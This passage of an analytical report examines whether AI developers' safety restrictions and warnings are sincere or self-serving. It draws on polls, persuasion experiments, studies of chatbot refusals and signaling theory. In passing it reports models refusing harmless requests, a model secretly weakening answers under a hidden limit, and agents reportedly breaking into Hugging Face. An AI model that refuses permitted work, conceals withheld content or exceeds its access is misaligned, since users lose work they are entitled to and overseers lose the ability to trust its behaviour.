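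The stock was also added to MSCI's global indexes at that day's close, which makes the gain even harder to interpret. The shares had risen by only about 7% in the morning, so more than half of the day's gain came later, as the deadline for index funds to buy approached. Investors may still have been responding to the essay during those hours. An analyst could separate the two causes somewhat by estimating how many shares the funds needed and comparing Anthropic with other AI stocks on the same day. Even then, investors could have responded to the essay for different reasons. For example, they might admire caution or expect the proposed law to hinder Anthropic's rivals.

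Amodei does not deny that caution can bring rewards. His essay describes a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and uses "market-like forces" to get others to copy it. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was why they chose Anthropic. He says this makes other companies much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

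On this account, good publicity is part of how a safety measure is supposed to work. Critics who observe that Anthropic benefits from its restraint are describing something the company intends, and the benefit alone isn't evidence of whether it cares more about the practice or the publicity. thezvi sees a practical weakness in the strategy, which is that new employees who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them and so give other companies a false impression. He also thinks Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate. If so, persuading others to copy them achieves less than Amodei hopes.

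### A slowdown for everyone

The political objections concern what Amodei wants the government to do. President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reported. He objected that America would give up its lead. China's president, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times wrote that it was an attempt to preserve American dominance through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The Chinese objection has some basis, since Amodei supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and openly wants any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead.

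After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar complaint about domestic competitors, Freedom Bunker reported. He argued that regulation would let companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" write the rules and then keep others out. He also complained that Amodei devoted pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. This second complaint would apply even if Anthropic had no commercial motive, because a regulator can misuse its power no matter who proposed it.

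The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that regulatory capture usually works this way. In UA.News's summary of his view, companies generally shape regulation slowly and in private, whereas the debate about AI is public and the public is already wary of the industry. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats Amodei's essays as the means of capture, but it applies less well to the draft bill that Anthropic had pitched to congressional staff, because the public learned of it through a leak.

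The draft also gave the government less power than the essay did. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In November Amodei proposed that an agency set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic wants the stronger version, it could revise its draft to match, and outsiders could easily check whether it had.

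Google's releases complicate the accusation that Anthropic was acting from self-interest. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and the end of November, and said that the latest ranked first on an index of coding agents. Because a rival was speeding up, Anthropic risked more by delaying, but its delay also did less to slow the field.

OpenAI responded to Amodei's essay within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published a statement titled *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. UA.News describes a system of levels in which a company must show it can manage the risks of one level before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing.

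OpenAI proposed measuring progress with perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. A model could also become much better at hacking after pretraining without becoming much better at predicting ordinary text, so perplexity alone might not measure the abilities that worried people most in 2026.

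Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it. They asked every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches called the two companies' statements "a chorus" and noted that OpenAI's included no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Without a threshold, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had reached the point at which it promised to stop.

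## What polls show about trust in developers' motives

Most of the critics and defenders in these six cases work in AI or write about it. The general public trusts people who warn about AI more than the published criticism suggests. From 13 to 15 September 2026, Public First, a London research firm, surveyed adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for Politico. It asked whether employees of AI laboratories truly believe that AI will kill us all, or whether their warnings are a marketing strategy to draw attention to their products. In all six countries more people chose sincerity than marketing, according to a Romanian press account of the poll, *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026).

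### How many people suspect marketing

Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each country, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). In the United States, 26% chose marketing. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, called these sceptics "a loud minority" and concluded that the public largely believes what AI leaders say.

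The first part of that is fair, but the second overstates the figure. The other 74% presumably include people who had no opinion. When Public First asked the same Americans whether AI development should pause, 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). If as many were undecided about motives, about 52% chose sincerity, twice the share for marketing but only a narrow majority.

Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 were more likely to choose marketing than those who voted for Kamala Harris. Dima does not give the size of the gap. If each group had 700 voters, a gap of less than about five points could easily be due to chance. Party loyalty may explain some of the difference, since Trump has called the warnings a "HOAX" and his former adviser David Sacks accuses those who issue them of exaggerating.

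Still, Landymore reports that 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 70% of Harris voters. The Blaze reports that 17% of each group thought that outcome almost certain. Some Trump voters may therefore believe in the danger but doubt the people who warn of it, though confirming this would require a breakdown of how the same voters answered both questions.

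### What the question left out

Public First asked people to choose between sincerity and marketing, but both can be true. Max Junestrand, who runs the AI company Legora, said in an interview that part of the industry's messaging may be marketing that exaggerates what the models can do. A respondent who thought the messaging was only partly marketing would have had no accurate answer.

The question also didn't offer the pretext reading as an answer. Someone who thinks that Anthropic is sincerely worried about AI, and that it also wants rules that would hinder its rivals, would probably have chosen sincerity. The 26% therefore estimates how many Americans hold the marketing reading when a pollster offers it to them, and gives almost no information about how many suspect regulatory capture.

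Another difficulty is that "AI will kill us all" is a stronger claim than most employees make. One Anthropic employee estimated that AI has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction. Dima quotes Didier Coeurnelle, an activist with PauseAI in Belgium, who said of this estimate that nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of exploding in flight. Someone who gives that estimate is seriously worried but does not necessarily think AI will kill everyone. Respondents who noticed the difference may have hesitated to choose sincerity, so the poll may understate how many people think the employees are honestly afraid.

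Readers can also mistake a question about employees for one about companies. Landymore described the 26% as people who thought "AI leaders" were staging a marketing stunt, but in Dima's account the question concerned employees. The difference matters because, about a week before the poll, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives" and saying that the people who build the technology sincerely believe it could kill everyone. Having just resigned in protest, he had little reason to advertise his former employer's products. Respondents who had him in mind could call the warnings sincere without believing Dario Amodei or Sam Altman.

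Others were probably thinking of Amodei, who had published his first essay on slowing down the day before the survey began. Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the idea. The publicity could have made the warnings seem more credible or more suspect. Repeating the question in a quieter month, once about employees and once about chief executives, would help separate these effects.

Fear of AI was already common before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In December 2025, four months before the announcement, YouGov polled 1,287 adults in the United Kingdom, and 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. The warnings of 2026 therefore cannot have created this concern, although they may have strengthened it.

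### Distrust of the companies

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey published on 30 September, 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot.

This distrust also predates the September warnings. In early May the polling firm co/efficient asked 1,566 registered American voters which of eight large technology and AI companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that 59% chose none of them or were unsure. Google came first with 10%. Veleonis is a consultancy that advises clients on public opinion, so it had an interest in saying the industry has a trust problem, but Quinnipiac's figures suggest much the same.

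More voters disliked than liked each of the eight executives in the survey. The gap was 3 points for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, 33 for Amodei, 51 for Altman and 66 for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Amodei's smaller gap doesn't show that his warnings made him more trusted than Altman, because the gap also depends on how many voters have an opinion of each man, and Amodei may simply be less famous. For example, if three-quarters of those with an opinion of an executive dislike him, the gap is 20 points when 40% of voters have an opinion (30% dislike him and 10% like him) and 40 points when 80% do.

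Surveys outside the United States also find that people dislike or distrust AI companies. About three in five Britons view them unfavourably, according to Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* adds that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. In Australia, only 4% of respondents to a survey by the national privacy regulator considered AI companies trustworthy, compared with 3% for social media companies, as Information Age's *Australians may love genAI, but we don't trust it* reports. Because that survey was about privacy, respondents were probably thinking about their personal data.

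Few of these answers concern the motives behind a safety restriction. When co/efficient asked voters how AI could help or harm them, 34% mentioned job losses and 32% misinformation. Someone who distrusts Altman because they expect to lose their job to a chatbot may have no view on why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

The same voters also distrust other institutions. In the May survey, 58% wanted more federal regulation of AI, but 83% did not trust Congress to do it responsibly. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 76% of Americans thought businesses in general were not doing enough to be transparent about how they use AI. The 74% figure for distrust of AI leaders therefore does not measure how many voters think the safety warnings are false.

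### Believing a warning from a company you distrust

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Because these shares add up to 147%, at least 47% of adults must hold both views.

The overlap between fear of AI and distrust of AI companies shows that people can distrust a company without thinking its warnings are baseless. They don't necessarily believe Anthropic or OpenAI, though, because their fear may come from films, academics or using a chatbot.

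To believe a warning, people need to think the speaker is honest and knows the subject, but to trust a company, they also need to think it will act responsibly on what it knows. In Coeurnelle's comparison, a passenger who believes the engineers' estimate of the risk has good reason to distrust an airline that keeps selling tickets. A passenger who thought the engineers had made it up would consider the airline dishonest but the plane safe. A sincere warning can therefore make people trust a company less if the company keeps building what it warns about.

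People who believe the warning but distrust the company would want someone else to supervise the company. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans support making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, and 9% oppose it. By the same arithmetic, at least 60% both distrust the leaders and support the standards. If most people who distrust the leaders thought the danger was an advertising trick, it would be odd for so many of them to accept slower progress to guard against it. But "independent safety standards" sound hard to object to, and some respondents may have wanted them because of concerns about privacy or jobs.

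Critics such as Vishal Misra could answer that a company would want exactly this public mood before lobbying for regulation. The poll is compatible with that view, but it also suggests that the public would not be satisfied with rules that let developers judge themselves.

People may not hold these beliefs very seriously. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June. In the survey, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of the whole sample, left AI off their list. People can easily tell a pollster that the world may end, or that an engineer sounds sincere, without giving the matter much weight.

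The share of Americans who seem worried also varies greatly with the question.

| Survey, 2026 | People asked | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May to June | Registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September | Adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

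Some of the increase may be real, since the first survey came before a summer of incidents and the other two came after it. But the wording of the questions may also matter, because a person who sees a 5% chance of disaster could reasonably say both that extinction is unlikely and that they are concerned about it. Anyone who cites one of these percentages as the share of people who "believe the warnings" should therefore include the question that was asked.

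Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, considers the Politico results a classic technology panic. He notes that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never use AI, and he expects their fear to fade as they gain experience. It might, but the evidence so far is not encouraging for developers. Many Britons use AI tools every day, and YouGov concluded from its December survey that exposure had not built trust. About 10.5 million Australians use ChatGPT, but only 4% of survey respondents there found AI companies trustworthy. Neither result refutes Chilson, because testing his prediction properly would mean following the same people as they began to use AI.

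### Too little caution or too much

The public mostly thinks developers are not cautious enough. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. When Quinnipiac offered four views on what AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. In each country in the Politico poll, 45% to 51% favoured a pause and 31% to 40% wanted development to continue. In Canada and Britain, 53% would rather let their country fall behind than put safety second.

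Many of the researchers and software developers who objected to Claude Fable 5 had the opposite complaint, that its safeguards blocked or weakened legitimate work. So two groups can both say they distrust Anthropic but want opposite things from it. People who already think the company is reckless may feel confirmed in that view if it loosens a classifier to satisfy biologists, while biologists may suspect that the danger is an excuse if it tightens one.

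The evidence about the public's views is much better than the evidence about specialists' views. Pollsters designed their samples to represent whole populations, while the specialists' views come from press interviews and online posts. People whom a classifier has just blocked have more reason to post than people who never noticed it. Sayash Kapoor's statement that Fable 5's hidden limit had met with "uniform disdain" was his impression of the reaction, not a measurement. Specialists also don't all want looser limits, and some of the loudest calls for a slowdown come from current and former laboratory staff.

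A survey could fill this gap fairly cheaply. A pollster could ask a random sample of working biologists, security researchers and AI engineers how often a model had refused a legitimate request, and then why they thought the developer had set the limit. The answer options should include fear of misuse, fear of lawsuits, publicity and hindering competitors, and respondents should be able to choose more than one.

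The poll should also ask about misuse separately from loss of control. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Most of the restrictions on Mythos and Fable 5 were meant to prevent misuse, but Politico's question about AI killing us all could easily make respondents think of runaway machines. A respondent might believe that an engineer really fears losing control of AI and still find it absurd that a chatbot won't discuss mitochondria.

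Most of the public wants AI companies to follow standards they don't set themselves, and specialists agree, if those quoted are typical. Derya Unutmaz, the immunologist whom Fable 5 refused to help, objected to a single company deciding which questions people may ask. An independent body would meet his objection, but if it set limits as broad as Anthropic's in June, Unutmaz still wouldn't get his answers.

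## Experiments on self-interested warnings, costly acts and refusals

Polls measure how many people doubt developers' motives, but they can't establish what causes the doubt. Researchers can test possible causes by changing one detail of a situation, such as whether a speaker profits from a warning, and comparing how people react. Psychologists have run such experiments on self-interested speakers for decades, and other researchers have recently begun to study chatbots that refuse requests.

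### When an act has two possible causes

In the early 1970s the psychologist Harold Kelley described the discounting principle. When an act has two plausible causes, observers give each less weight than if it were the only one. A waiter who smiles at a customer may be friendly or may want a tip, so the smile is weak evidence of friendliness. Similarly, if limiting a model protects the public and also makes money for the developer, observers who notice the money will give less weight to concern for the public as a motive.

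Discounting is reasonable up to a point. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company cares enough about safety to restrict a model even at a loss, and an independent 50% chance that the restriction will make money. The company will restrict the model if either is true, so when it does, the observer should raise the probability that it cares about safety from 50% to 67%. If the observer then learns that the restriction is profitable, the probability should return to 50% but fall no lower, because the profit only removes the restriction's value as evidence. A critic who concludes from the profit alone that the company doesn't care about safety goes too far.

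Kelley called the opposite case augmentation. When an act requires a sacrifice, observers give more weight to the motive that must have outweighed it. In the example above, an observer who learned that the restriction lost money would become certain that the company cared about safety. Augmentation explains why a costly signal might persuade people, but only if they know about the sacrifice and believe it is real.

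Discounting may also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles under the names of trusted and distrusted sources. At first the students changed their opinions more often when they trusted the source, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Later researchers could reproduce this only under certain conditions. If something similar happens with AI, some people may remember a warning about a dangerous model after forgetting why they doubted the company that issued it.

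### Arguing against one's own interest

In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether a disreputable speaker could become persuasive by arguing against his own interest. People read a newspaper interview in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Readers had no reason to like him any better in that case, but they could not see what he would gain from stronger courts.

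In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied the reasoning behind this effect. They gave people a speech in favour of protecting the environment, along with details of the speaker's background or audience. Some details, such as ties to business, led people to expect the opposite opinion. When the speech contradicted their expectations, people thought the speaker less biased and found the speech more persuasive.

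Eagly and her colleagues distinguished reporting bias from knowledge bias. A speaker with a reporting bias says something other than what he believes, perhaps to please an audience. A speaker with a knowledge bias is honest but has learned mainly one side of the matter. People who read safety restrictions as marketing usually accuse AI executives of a reporting bias. But employees who spend every day among colleagues worried about AI could have a knowledge bias, and evidence that they are sincere would not rule it out.

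An AI developer's warning is hard to classify as for or against its interest, because the developer is admitting a danger and advertising the product's power at the same time. The effect also varies with the audience. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) called such talk effective for raising funds "but a scary pitch to consumers", and reported that several chief executives privately feared a movement to ban AI. People who think of investors will expect a chief executive to describe a frighteningly capable model and will discount the warning, while people who think of nervous customers, or of the government order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, will find it surprising and therefore more credible. A call for regulation is similarly ambiguous, because it seems to go against the speaker's interest, like the criminal's plea for stronger courts, until listeners decide that the rules would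 mainly hurt the speaker's competitors.

The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on focus groups in July and August for *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In its first script, Engagious told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, an incident most participants had not heard about. The firm reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

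Engagious also changed other arguments between the rounds, so this was not a controlled comparison, and its summary gives no sample sizes or scores. Still, the discounting principle predicts this result, since an incident with an outside victim gives people less reason to suspect the speaker. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including testing by the Department of Energy and tighter export controls on chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That weakens the theory that companies must frighten the public to win support for regulation, at least for these policies.

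Accusations of bias can also reduce a speaker's influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The chatbot changed fewer minds when the researchers had first portrayed it as politically biased. A chatbot correcting someone about economics is very different from a chief executive warning about weapons, but the experiment makes it plausible that charges such as David Sacks's "fear-mongering" make warnings less credible even to people who never examine the charge.

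### Whether admitting a commercial motive helps

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994 that people gradually learn how advertisers and salespeople try to influence them. Once people recognise something as a persuasion tactic, they interpret it differently. A shop assistant's compliment seems kind until the customer realises that every customer gets one. Readers learn to recognise a tactic in this way from Gary Marcus's phrase "scare, hype", followed by release. A reader who has learned the pattern from GPT-2 may see it in every later warning, including ones that don't fit.

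In 2003, Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier tested whether a company could reduce such suspicion by admitting what it stood to gain. They described corporate projects that benefited the public, and varied how obvious the company's own benefit was and which motive the company gave. People rated the company lowest when its benefit was obvious but it claimed to be acting purely for the public. The effect was strongest among people who had thought about the company's reasons before rating it.

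Their participants were 160 students at one American university, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception*. Grier told the magazine that people objected to "the perception of deception", not to the project itself. Summarising the research for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Coppock (2003) concluded that a company may do best to "come right out and say so". OpenAI did this when it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning.

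*Sustainability or Profitability?* (De Vries, Terwel and colleagues, 2015) reported a larger effect for energy companies. Dutch participants read about a fictitious oil company that was investing in carbon capture, which keeps carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere. The company gave either the environment or profit as its reason. In all three experiments, participants rated the company higher on greenwashing, or pretending to be greener than it was, when it cited the environment.

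Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad (2024), in *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited*, repeated the second experiment in Norway with far more people and found almost no difference. The table gives average suspicion of greenwashing out of 7. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings.

| Experiment | People | Environmental motive | Profit motive | Effect size |
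|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries and colleagues, 1 | 57, some of whom read no motive | 5.50 | 3.56 | 1.26 |
| De Vries and colleagues, 2 | 46 | 4.96 | 3.65 | 0.98 |
| De Vries and colleagues, 3 | 54 | 5.17 | 3.43 | 1.43 |
| Løhre and colleagues | About 175 | 4.30 | 4.41 | −0.09 |

The Norwegian result deserves more weight. Løhre and colleagues registered their plan in advance, and their 95% confidence interval extends only to 0.21 in the direction of the original effect. The original researchers' samples were so small that they could reliably detect only very large effects, and they excluded 37 of 194 people for failing control questions. The studies were also done in different countries and years. The Dutch researchers ran their second experiment in 2010, during a public argument over a planned carbon-capture site, so participants may have been unusually suspicious.

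Løhre and colleagues also measured how much people liked the company. Companies that cited the environment scored about half a point higher out of 7 than those that cited profit. Companies that cited both scored 0.4 points higher than those that cited only profit, and did not differ clearly from those that cited only the environment. On this evidence, an AI developer that admitted a commercial motive alongside a safety motive would lose little goodwill, but might not reduce suspicion much.

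This is less encouraging than Forehand and Grier's result, but the two experiments differed. Forehand and Grier made the company's benefit obvious to some participants, whereas in the Norwegian experiment nobody pointed out that a company citing the environment might also profit. Silence about a commercial motive may therefore do little harm until someone else mentions it, which for Anthropic and OpenAI will happen within hours.

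Løhre and colleagues describe research by Tamar Makov and George Newman, who found that people rated a company's environmental project worse when it also raised profits than when the company gained nothing. Sometimes people preferred a purely commercial project to one that helped both the company and the environment. An open refusal to help competitors might likewise cause less resentment than a safety restriction that hurts them.

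Makov and Newman used relatively green companies, such as the clothing brand Patagonia. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, so it is closer to Patagonia than to an oil company, and people may be less forgiving when its restrictions turn out to be profitable. This could partly explain the anger over Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development, though nobody has tested whether the same limit from a company without that reputation would have annoyed people less.

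### How people judge a chatbot that refuses

Most people encounter a safety restriction when a chatbot refuses a request. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 Americans and compared five kinds of chatbot reply: a refusal without a reason, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal that suggested a safer topic, a partial answer, and a full answer. The partial answers were deliberately vague, with no mention that anything was missing.

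The researchers gave each participant eight requests, each with a purpose. For example, a participant asked "How do vaccines work?" either as a medical student or as someone preparing a speech full of false claims about vaccines. Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7. The averages below come from adding the researchers' estimated effects to the score for a full answer.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Seemed transparent | Frustration |
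|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Refusal with a safer topic | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Refusal without explanation | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Explaining a refusal made it seem much more transparent but only a little more satisfying. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how chatbots decline requests, cites an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which people found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than informative ones.

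The finding most relevant to Fable 5 is that people rated partial answers about as transparent as refusals with an explanation, although the partial answers concealed that the chatbot was holding something back. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial answers because users like them. Anthropic's hidden limit worked similarly, and it angered researchers far more than most open refusals had. Zheng and colleagues did not test how people would rate a partial answer after learning it was partial, so their recommendation may hold only while users don't find out.

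The purpose participants were assigned made almost no difference to how ethically appropriate they rated a reply. The kind of reply explained about 22% of the variation in those ratings, and the purpose explained 0.04%. This could mean that people object to refusals even when a refusal would prevent harm. But the participants were only playing a role, and the requests were ordinary questions about vaccines, diets or classic jokes. Refusing them looks silly, much as Fable 5's refusal to discuss mitochondria did. People might be more tolerant of a chatbot that refused to explain how to culture a dangerous virus.

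Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied how often a chatbot can refuse before an explanation stops helping. They showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, with correct answers, false answers and either zero, two or four refusals. Half of those who saw refusals also got a short reason. On a scale from 1 to 5, the reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 among people who saw two refusals. Among those who saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could easily be chance.

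The rate of four in 18, or 22%, came from a test of false refusals. In such tests, researchers give a model harmless requests, often ones that resemble dangerous requests, and count how many it declines. One model fully refused 23.4% of the harmless requests in a test called XSB. These scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often a model refuses ordinary users, who mostly ask questions that are easier to recognize as harmless.

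Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, so its average user probably encountered them less often than anyone who saw refusals in this experiment, though biologists encountered them far more often. If Nahar and colleagues' result extends to safety restrictions, Anthropic's visible notices would have placated users who rarely encountered the safeguards but done little for biologists.

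Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. People who saw two explained refusals rated their satisfaction with all 18 replies at 3.21 on average, compared with 3.38 for people who saw no refusals. The difference is small and only just statistically significant. It suggests that each refusal slightly lowers customer satisfaction. The developer also has to supply the computing that misuse classifiers require.

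Nahar and colleagues thought people might trust a chatbot's other answers more after seeing it decline to guess. But people who saw refusals rated those answers no more accurate than people who saw none did. This counts against the idea that users will read refusals as a costly signal.

However, the chatbot said it had found too little information or conflicting information, and it never mentioned safety. A safety refusal could be more annoying because it implies that the user might be dangerous. Løhre and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought worse of someone who refused meat on moral grounds than of someone who just disliked the taste. A refusal that cites misuse might cause similar resentment. But people might be more willing to accept a refusal that protects others than one that reveals the chatbot's ignorance.

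### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied how much an AI developer lost or gained from a restriction and then asked people to judge the motive. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes one of the closest, an online experiment from April 2026. In it, 635 Chinese adults read social media posts about a risk from AI, attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. The data can show whether people believe a company less than a scientist, but the posts did not vary what the company stood to gain. *AI-washing* (2025), a study of 401 people, compared what a company said about using AI with what it actually did, but it concerned ordinary business claims, not safety.

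A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Each participant would read a short news report about a fictional developer that withholds a model because it could help someone attack computer networks. The researchers would randomly vary four details of the report across participants.

| Detail | First version | Second version | What it would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The restriction loses the developer $500 million in sales | It brings in $500 million in new contracts | Whether a cost makes the developer seem more sincere |
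| Competitors | The developer's own staff lose access too | Only competitors lose access | Whether an exemption makes people suspect a pretext |
| Danger | Independent testers confirm it | Only the developer has tested the model | Whether confirmation reduces suspicion of marketing |
| Stated reason | Safety alone | Safety and commercial advantage | Whether admitting a commercial motive helps |

A survey described in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked whether people trusted the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits". This question is a useful starting point, but it sets safety against profit, although a restriction can serve both. Participants should instead rate separately whether the developer believes its warning, whether it is exaggerating the danger, whether it wants to hinder competitors, and whether the restriction protects people. If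 independent confirmation of the warning reduced the suspicion of exaggeration but not the suspicion about competitors, people would be correctly separating the marketing reading from the pretext reading.

With about 1,050 participants, the experiment would have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of any one detail as small as a fifth of a standard deviation in ratings. Testing whether the effect of money depends on independent confirmation would take about 4,200 participants for a difference of the same size. The researchers should register their analysis in advance, given what happened to the greenwashing result. They should also repeat the experiment with real companies' names, because people who already distrust Anthropic or OpenAI may ignore a loss that would impress them from an unfamiliar company.

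In the main experiment, participants would learn the cost as a fact. Outsiders rarely know it for certain, so a further version could attribute the $500 million figure either to the developer or to an independent auditor. If the developer seemed sincere only when the figure came from the auditor, a company that really gave up money would gain little trust by announcing the loss without an auditor's confirmation.

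Testing the effect of hidden limits requires a separate experiment in which people use a chatbot for a real task and all get some deliberately weakened answers. The researchers would tell one group about the weakening as it happened, a second group after the task but before they rated their trust in the developer, and a third group only after the ratings. Comparing the second and third groups would measure how much trust a developer loses when users discover a hidden limit, and comparing the first and second would measure how much of that loss a notice could have prevented.

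## What makes a restriction convincing: the cases compared

Economists have studied when people should believe someone whose motives they cannot see. Michael Spence gave the best-known account in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot tell in advance which applicants will work well. But if good workers find it easier to earn a degree, employers can learn something from a degree even when the course taught nothing useful. If every applicant could earn one with the same effort, everyone would, and employers would learn nothing.

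*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) models an informed person who sends a message to someone whose decision will affect them both. A false message carries no penalty in itself. As their interests diverge, the listener can rely only on vaguer statements, and eventually should ignore the message altogether. An AI developer that gains whenever people think its model is powerful has a reason to issue warnings whether or not they are true, so a sensible listener gives little weight to the warnings alone.

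Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this reasoning to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They described four ways to make a signal costly, and the six cases include something like each.

- Tying hands means making a public promise that is embarrassing to break. Anthropic did this in 2023 when it promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but it later made the promise conditional.
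- A sunk cost is one that the company pays at the start and cannot recover, such as Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.
- Instalment costs continue into the future. A misuse classifier uses extra computing on every answer.
- A reducible cost is one that the company pays now but may win back later. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, then sold a public model of the same class.

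One of CSET's examples of a costly signal was Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude until a competitor had released a similar product. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a rival.

A restriction costs a sincere developer and a cynical one the same amount of money, but the sincere developer also values preventing the harm. Suppose withholding a model loses $300 million in sales, and a sincere developer would pay $400 million to avoid the harm it expects. The sincere developer withholds the model, while the cynical developer, which doesn't care about the harm, sells it. But if withholding also brings in $350 million through publicity, the cynical developer gains $50 million by withholding too, and outsiders can no longer tell the two apart.

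### How far a restriction should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this more exact:

posterior odds of sincerity = prior odds × P(restriction if sincere) / P(restriction if self-interested)

The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% means odds of 1 and 80% means odds of 4. A "self-interested" developer here is one that restricts a model only when the restriction benefits the developer.

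Suppose a sincere developer would impose a certain restriction with probability 0.8 and a self-interested one with probability 0.2. Seeing the restriction should then multiply an observer's odds that the developer is sincere by four. An observer who began at 50% should move to 80%, and one who began at 20% should move to 50%. If the restriction is profitable, so that a self-interested developer would impose it with probability 0.7, the odds should rise by a factor of only 1.14.

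| Belief in sincerity beforehand | After a costly restriction | After one that may be either | After a profitable restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 64% | 53% |
| 20% | 50% | 31% | 22% |

The middle column is for an observer who thinks the restriction is equally likely to be costly or profitable. Most outsiders in the six cases are in roughly this position, because they rarely know what a developer lost.

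These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often sincere or self-interested developers restrict their models, and real companies have mixed motives. But the example shows that two people can see the same restriction, reason correctly and still disagree by 30 percentage points because they started with different opinions of the company. So some of the trust gap would remain even if everyone were reasonable.

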